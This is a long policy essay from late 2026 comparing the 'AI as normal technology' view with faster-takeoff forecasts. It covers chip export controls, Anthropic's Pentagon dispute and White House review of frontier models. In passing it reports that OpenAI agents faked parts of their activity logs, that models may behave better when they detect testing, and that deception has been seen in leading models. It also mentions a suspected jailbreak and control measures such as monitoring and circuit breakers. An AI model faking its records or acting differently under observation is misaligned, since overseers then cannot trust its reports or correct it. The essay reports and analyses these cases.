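Populists can campaign against AI without agreeing on how powerful it will become, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers behind the ordinary-technology view, think good policy depends on that question. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet, which they also call normal technologies. They expect it to change society over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

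The market-minded Internet Governance Project holds a similar view, but Narayanan and Kapoor want more from government.

### How a new method becomes a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often lump together as AI progress:

1. Researchers invent a more capable method, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn the method into products.
3. People and firms decide to use the products.
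4. Whole industries reorganize their work around them.

Different things limit the speed of each stage. The program AlphaZero took a few hours to get better at chess than any human, because it could play itself millions of times and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers could try harder roads only after the cars had proved safe on easier ones. Reorganizing work can take even longer. Electricity did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around it.

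Narayanan and Kapoor distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which rewards memorized knowledge. But lawyers also make judgments that have no single correct answer, and those are much harder to test.

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. This is a good objection because factories were slow to adopt electricity while people worked out how to use it, and an AI system that could learn a job the way a new employee does would remove much of that delay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would fail if someone built and deployed such a system within the next decade.

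### Keeping control with ordinary tools

Narayanan and Kapoor care more about how much power people give an AI system than about how intelligent it is. A company can restrict a system to the data and tools it needs, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. These methods come from cybersecurity and accident prevention, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision.

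They also think companies will catch badly behaved systems early, because a system has to perform well on small decisions before anyone trusts it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

The Hugging Face hack doesn't fit this view well, because it began in a test and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risk to come from deployment. But they also recommend defenses at the target, and the target's own defenders stopped the hack.

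### Resilience instead of limits on who may build

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In practice it means screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to report software flaws, and helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators use AI to find their own weaknesses. The alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who may build or obtain powerful models.

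Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation partly because it relies on a single barrier. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, and a cheaper way to train models could remove the barrier at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions would concentrate AI in fewer companies, which would make other dangers worse, and that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

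Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their economics but thought that cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary rules. They concede that attackers don't have to wait for companies to reorganize. Slow adoption therefore offers no protection against misuse, and the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

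Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies instead of the people who do the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June export-control order that led Anthropic to shut off two models rates high on this scale. SB 53 rates low, because a legislature passed it and it mostly requires disclosure. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

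The best historical example for the ordinary-technology view is encryption. The federal government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But computer security fits this view better than biology does, since a pathogen has no quick fix.

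A bigger problem is that resilience needs competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that Washington is bad at this work and had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support. So far, Congress has moved no faster on their remedy than on the ones they oppose. Kapoor is a fellow at Mozilla, which makes open-source software, so his employer has an interest in keeping models open.

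The legal review Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't count against laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or other present harms. They think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality and surveillance matter far more than catastrophe, which makes them natural allies of the accountability groups.

### What the *AI 2027* authors accept

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead describes a future in which AI systems take over AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and superintelligence soon follows. Three of its authors later joined Narayanan and Kapoor to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk.

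Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They expect AI to beat experts on most existing tests soon, yet none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both support outside audits, more expertise in government and keeping today's AI away from critical systems, and both think rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

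| | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit on progress | How well AI can do research | How fast systems can learn from the real world |
| Strong AGI | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and not from work in a lab alone |
| Human work | Strong AGI does almost all of it better and more cheaply | People stay better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Control without solving alignment | Fails as AI becomes superhuman | Can keep working |

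Both teams expect the world to look fairly ordinary until about 2029, so a calm economy in 2026 isn't evidence for either team over the other. Judging which is right requires looking at narrower questions.

### Four questions of fact

| Question | Who relies on a high answer | Who relies on a low answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do capabilities grow? | Halt advocates, and Amodei in his call for pacing | Safety reformers who hope to strengthen weak laws in time |
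| How fast does AI spread through the economy? | Accelerationists who count the lives lost to delay, and populists who expect mass job losses | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to have time to adapt |
| How hard is alignment? | Those who want a halt lasting many years | Labs that hope an extra year or two will be enough |
| How much does AI research speed itself up? | The *AI 2027* authors, and China hawks who think a short lead could be decisive | Anyone who expects to see trouble coming and respond |

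Accountability groups need none of these answers, since their complaint is about how companies already use AI.

### How fast do capabilities grow?

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the evaluator METR. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

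That doesn't mean a model can replace an engineer for 27 hours, because the tasks are mostly software and a model that fails half the time needs supervision. Models were also much weaker when METR asked for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically during training.

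Statisticians have questioned the numbers too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at METR's rate, but change the doubling time by less than 10%.

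Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap would put real work only about 18 months behind if both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

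The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Such fast progress on whole jobs weakens the claim that AI improves only at tests. A comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. An agent that still fails most projects probably doesn't meet that standard, but later ones soon might.

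### Did forecasters expect this?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a late-2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd also cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

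Shorter-term forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, then decided in March that this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 27 hours METR reported in November came from a different set of tasks, but it suggests that the first prediction was reasonable.

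Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) claims that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by about 20 points. The prediction has survived so far, because the bots only tied with the professionals, but the next few tournaments will test it properly.

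### How fast does AI spread through the economy?

By the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected. Todd notes that *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it.

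The wider economy has changed less. U.S. unemployment was 4.0% in November, though payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. The count excludes people who weren't hired because of AI, and companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

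In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised GDP by about 0.3%. This estimate excludes any gains from using AI, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large."

The ordinary-technology view has held up well on economic effects. This weakens the accelerationist case as well as predictions of mass unemployment. If hospitals need ten years to make use of a better model, delaying that model by a few months may cause far fewer deaths than Andreessen assumes.

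### How hard is alignment?

Nobody has a measure of alignment comparable to METR's time horizon. In the Asterisk piece, both teams agree that companies haven't solved alignment, that tests miss some misbehavior, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about whether outside controls will still work on much stronger systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. Tests of a model may be less reliable than measurements of an asteroid, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception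 in leading models, but treat it as an engineering problem.

Monitoring depends on accurate records, but OpenAI agents faked parts of their activity logs. The incident doesn't show that control is impossible, because engineers can store logs where an agent can't change them. But a leading lab had neglected this ordinary precaution, which weakens the ordinary-technology view because it relies on companies taking such precautions.

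### Does AI research speed itself up?

AI could double the speed of research without causing an explosion. An explosion depends on each improvement making the next one come sooner. If every step of progress took 6 months instead of 12, progress would be fast but steady. But if the first step took 12 months and each later step took three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many steps would fit into four years.

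METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this question. METR concluded that AI might be about doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra AI labor, though the shortage could still slow things down later.

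Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The accounts are hard to reconcile because in October the company had credited its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. They could both be true if research is getting harder and AI's help only keeps progress steady.

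Narayanan and Kapoor expect the real world to limit any such loop, because better research code doesn't make a clinical trial finish sooner. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Settling this question would probably change more minds than settling any of the other three.

### What would people still disagree about?

Suppose everyone agreed that the next generation of AI had a 1% chance of killing billions of people and would otherwise cure several common diseases. A halt advocate would reject that risk, but someone with one of those diseases might accept it.

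Equality matters to civil-rights groups and Sanders whether AI progress is fast or slow. Civil-rights groups would ask who gets the cures and who had a say in the risk, and Sanders would still want the public to own half the companies. The word "normal" can also sound like an instruction to accept what companies are doing. Watters (2026) rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

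The dispute over liberty is partly factual. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so solid evidence of danger would weaken their objection. Many libertarians would still want the government to punish misuse and leave developers alone. The evidence also wouldn't settle how certain a government must be before it takes away freedoms that may be harmless, given that waiting for proof exposes people to a danger they never accepted.

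People would also disagree about whom to trust to carry out the remedy. A halt requires inspectors with access to data centers around the world, so someone who fears a surveillance state more than a runaway AI could accept all of the halt advocates' factual claims and still oppose the treaty.

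## Competition with China and government control of frontier models

China hawks judge AI policies by whether they keep the United States ahead of China. They expect the leading country to have stronger weapons, better hackers and a faster-growing economy, so they see a Chinese lead as a danger in itself. But people have used this goal to defend opposite policies on both chip sales and the review of new American models.

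### Should America sell China its chips?

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips. Since October 2022 the federal government has used export controls to keep the most powerful ones out of China, though it has moved the cutoff several times.

| | Withhold the chips | Sell the chips |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the competition | Who has the most computing power | Whose technology the world builds on |
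| What sales to China do | Supply what Chinese labs lack most | Keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips and software |
| What a ban does | Preserves America's lead | Hands Huawei a protected market and the money to improve |
| Smuggling | Governments can limit it with tracking and more inspectors | Either the problem is small or it makes a ban pointless |
| Chinese chip output | Will stay far behind for years | Will grow quickly, and faster under a ban |
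| Who argues this | Anthropic, many safety reformers and many China hawks | Nvidia and David Sacks |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended chip sales to China in 2025 by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared selling China advanced chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Chinese labs compete with Anthropic for customers.

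Safety reformers and China hawks often support the same controls for different reasons. Hawks want a lead over China to win the race, while Amodei would use part of that lead for safety work. The alliance could therefore break down once someone asks the labs to slow down.

### Smuggling, Chinese output and substitution

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Sacks has played down the problem, pointing out that server racks weigh about two tons each and that inspectors can count them.

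But a buyer can also order chips openly through a company in another country and then pass them on. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that U.S. prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Chinese engineers can also rent chips in a foreign data center over the internet. The racks stay where they are, so counting them would not detect this use.

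Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If both estimates are roughly right, smugglers brought in about 70% as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and Nvidia's chips were better. Enforcement may therefore matter as much as where Washington sets the cutoff. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese chipmakers planned to triple their output in 2026, so Kessler's figure probably understates what China makes now. Even a tripling would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, which sells millions of AI chips a year.

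The case for sales depends most on the idea that Chinese companies will buy Huawei's chips only if they can't get Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero, and he blamed American policy. But Beijing had also discouraged its companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. In December 2025, Sacks himself said China was rejecting a better Nvidia chip, the H200, because it wanted to make its own chips. If Beijing is determined to become independent, it will buy American chips only while it needs them, and the sales will give China computing power without making it dependent in the long run.

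The argument for selling chips is stronger when the buyer is a third country. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that can't buy from Nvidia has a reason to turn to Huawei, though Huawei can't export many chips while it is struggling to supply China.

America's narrow lead over China doesn't clearly support either side of the debate over chip controls. Sacks and Amodei both put the lead at a year or less, despite four years of controls. Supporters of sales can argue that this shows the controls have failed, while supporters of controls can argue that the lead would otherwise be gone. The Internet Governance Project lists a run of strong Chinese open-weight models from mid-2026, including GLM 5.2 from Zhipu AI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. A chip ban does little to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The Internet Governance Project reports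 that Anthropic and OpenAI executives privately warned officials about this practice.

On balance, the figures support withholding the best chips from China for the next few years, if enforcement improves. The case would be weaker if Chinese factories could make millions of competitive chips.

### Rules and bills in December 2026

In December 2025, Trump announced a compromise that would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25% of the proceeds. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government still decides on H200 sales case by case and that the chip is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. Congress is now trying to write a limit into law. The table combines information from Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens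 AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) and The Business Times.

| Measure | What it does | Status on December 9 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 policy | Lets the government approve sales to China case by case | In force |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas access | Requires licenses to limit foreign access to advanced computing | In force since November 19 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress more power over chip exports | In the House's final defense bill |
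| Chip Security Act | Would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling | In the House's final defense bill |
| Match Act | Would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment, such as that of the Dutch company ASML | In the House's final defense bill |

The defense bill is a good vehicle because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain this year.

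Lawmakers moved faster after questioning Huang in early December. They asked whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China, and about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who U.S. officials allege is a Chinese spy. The allegations strengthen the case for tracking chips, but they are irrelevant to whether selling chips openly would make China dependent on them. Congress is close to settling the debate over open sales, partly because their best-known advocate has lost credibility.

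The chip controls also complicate diplomacy. The Internet Governance Project calls Anthropic's position incoherent because it supports a slowdown that needs Chinese cooperation while also seeking to deny China semiconductors. That is too harsh, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties while restricting trade in technology. American negotiators could also offer to ease the controls, and chip tracking could later help inspectors check compliance with a treaty. But Chinese leaders may reasonably suspect that a safety agreement is another way to keep China behind.

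### The contract terms Anthropic refused

Hawks also want the military to adopt the best American models quickly, which raises the question of who decides how it may use them. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how this question led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

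That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. The limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce them technically.

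On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

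Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense, and formally designated it a risk on March 3. The next day, the Pentagon official who had written the memo supporting the designation told Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

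The Pentagon had a more serious argument than its public posts suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Pentagon officials said this made them doubt that the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. A military can't easily depend on a supplier that might object during an operation, even if the supplier's motives are good.

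### Two courts, two statutes

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing, and misused a procurement statute aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever vendor it likes, but she objected to the administration's much broader punishment of the company.

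A month later, the Pentagon won 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That case concerned a separate designation under a 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

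Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case it lost, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

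### Who took Anthropic's side?

The dispute cut across the usual alliances. In FIRE, EFF and others' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), two civil-liberties groups joined the libertarian Cato Institute and the industry-backed Chamber of Progress in supporting Anthropic. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the center-right technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, the American Civil Liberties Union, and a group of former service secretaries and retired officers all submitted briefs in the Washington case. The technology trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

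Supporters of the Pentagon appealed to democracy. Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces, which many populists would applaud. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

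Elected officials should make military decisions. That is a reason to buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, but it doesn't justify a boycott by every defense contractor. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" also won't restrict a new kind of surveillance if Congress hasn't, which is why accountability groups want limits in statute.

The dispute challenges the theory that a careful lab makes the whole industry safer. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, and Hegseth had already told Anthropic he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The "race to the top" works when customers or recruits reward caution, but here a very large customer punished it. OpenAI said its agreement included safeguards, so Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms a little, although Amodei dismissed those safeguards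 as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

### A voluntary review with consequences

After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in the spring, Trump signed an order on June 2 to review models with strong hacking skills before release. Under The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review works in four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack.
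2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access.

The order expressly creates no mandatory license. According to Lawfare, a site on national-security law, critics of an earlier draft had warned that voluntary review could become mandatory licensing, and Trump cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the final order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it.

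Ten days later, the government issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, until July 1. The order came three days after Fable's public release and covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the order partly to a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and provided no report of an expert evaluation.

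OpenAI followed on June 26, when it confirmed that pressure from the administration had led it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default". In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use new models, a choice the labs had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

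Officials finished the framework in early August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the government will ask to review only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. The exemption for American open-weight models helps start-ups and pleases Nvidia, whose chief executive had organized a letter from more than 100 companies against restricting open models. But the exemption makes little sense as a security rule, because developers can't recall open models after releasing them.

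### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to act and faces consequences if it acts without permission. The order does not require permission, but the Fable shutdown showed companies that officials could take a model off the market days after its launch, and the limits on GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem appeared afterward. Business customers might also avoid a model that the government had not checked.

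Conner points out that the administration still had not published the framework in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a company in the program could share its models with foreign governments. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that had made the same argument in August. The center's paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

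Some critics who are not among Trump's usual opponents also describe the arrangement as licensing. The Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

For the three leading labs, "licensing" is a fair description of how the system works. The best objection is that OpenAI chose to cooperate and no law would have punished it for refusing. Just Security, another legal site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory license without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and a company that "volunteers" has little to sue over, so the lack of a statute protects companies less than it seems to,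 though one willing to fight in court might still win.

### What the camps gained and lost

Accelerationists won a shorter review and an exemption for open models, but they also face case-by-case interventions without clear rules, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*. Hawks are divided because a review that keeps dangerous hacking tools from foreign spies also delays American companies. RANE, a risk-analysis company, warns that the restrictions could lead foreign customers to choose Chinese developers.

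Safety reformers got the federal testing before release that they had sought for years, but not in the form they wanted. The test covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. Only a planned release triggers it, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face hack, which began in an internal test. The standard is classified, so the public can't check it, and developers can't appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "almost vibes-based system" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS. His criticism supports the reformers' belief that the government needs to build expertise before it gains power over developers.

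The U.S. government made a company withdraw two frontier models almost overnight, which halt advocates can cite as clear evidence that governments can act when they are frightened. But the June order and the export controls restricted access to finished models and left companies free to train stronger ones.

### Power in the president's hands

Government control can concentrate power, even though people usually propose it as a remedy for concentrated private power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if the White House vets models, it can block the labs' revenue. A president could begin by asking for safety tests and later demand that models avoid certain opinions. RUSI sees a less visible version of the problem, in which decisions about who may use the strongest models move out of open politics.

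The Pentagon dispute gives grounds for this worry. In February Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences", and a judge later found that his administration had punished the company for criticizing it. By June the administration could delay Anthropic's products on the basis of secret evidence. No public evidence shows that the Fable shutdown was retaliation, and officials may simply have thought the model was dangerous. But without written criteria, people outside the government could not tell which motive was behind the shutdown.

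The same objection applies to some remedies on the left. Under Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership, a president who gained influence over the commission managing the shares could pressure every big lab at once. The objection applies even more strongly to a worldwide halt, which would need inspectors with far wider powers.

Safety reformers answer that the solution is a law with published criteria, deadlines, appeals and outside evaluators. That would be a big improvement, but the D.C. Circuit's decision shows how much would depend on the wording. Congress passed the 2018 supply chain law and assigned a court to review decisions under it, yet the Pentagon has so far succeeded in using the law to exclude an American company that had openly refused two uses of its product. A law on frontier models would need to define the dangers narrowly enough that officials could not treat a policy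 disagreement as a security risk. It could also separate the people who test a model from the officials who can block it, so that no president could do both alone.

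## Congress, the states and the fight over preemption

Only Congress can pass a national law on frontier models with published criteria, deadlines and appeals. But the main bipartisan proposal of 2026 would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, and even groups that had been asking Congress for safety rules immediately opposed that provision.

Preemption divides the camps more sharply than any single rule because it determines who can write later rules. A deadline for labs to report accidents matters to a few companies and the people who watch them, while a broad preemption clause could cancel a state's limits on chatbots for children and its rules for hiring software, and block laws it might pass after future scandals. Accelerationists would gain the light national law they have wanted for years. Accountability groups and populists would lose the most because they have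 won more in the states than at the federal level. Safety reformers are split, since some would give up state laws for strong national ones.

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The federal minimum wage is a floor. The federal spam law of 2003 was mostly a ceiling, and it replaced a stricter California law that was about to take effect.

### One rulebook or fifty?

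Supporters of a national standard point out that a frontier model is the same product in every state. If California makes a company change how it trains a model, users in Texas get the changed model too, though they can't vote for California's legislators. Each state that writes its own definitions and deadlines also adds legal costs. And the federal government has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a state agency can't easily get.

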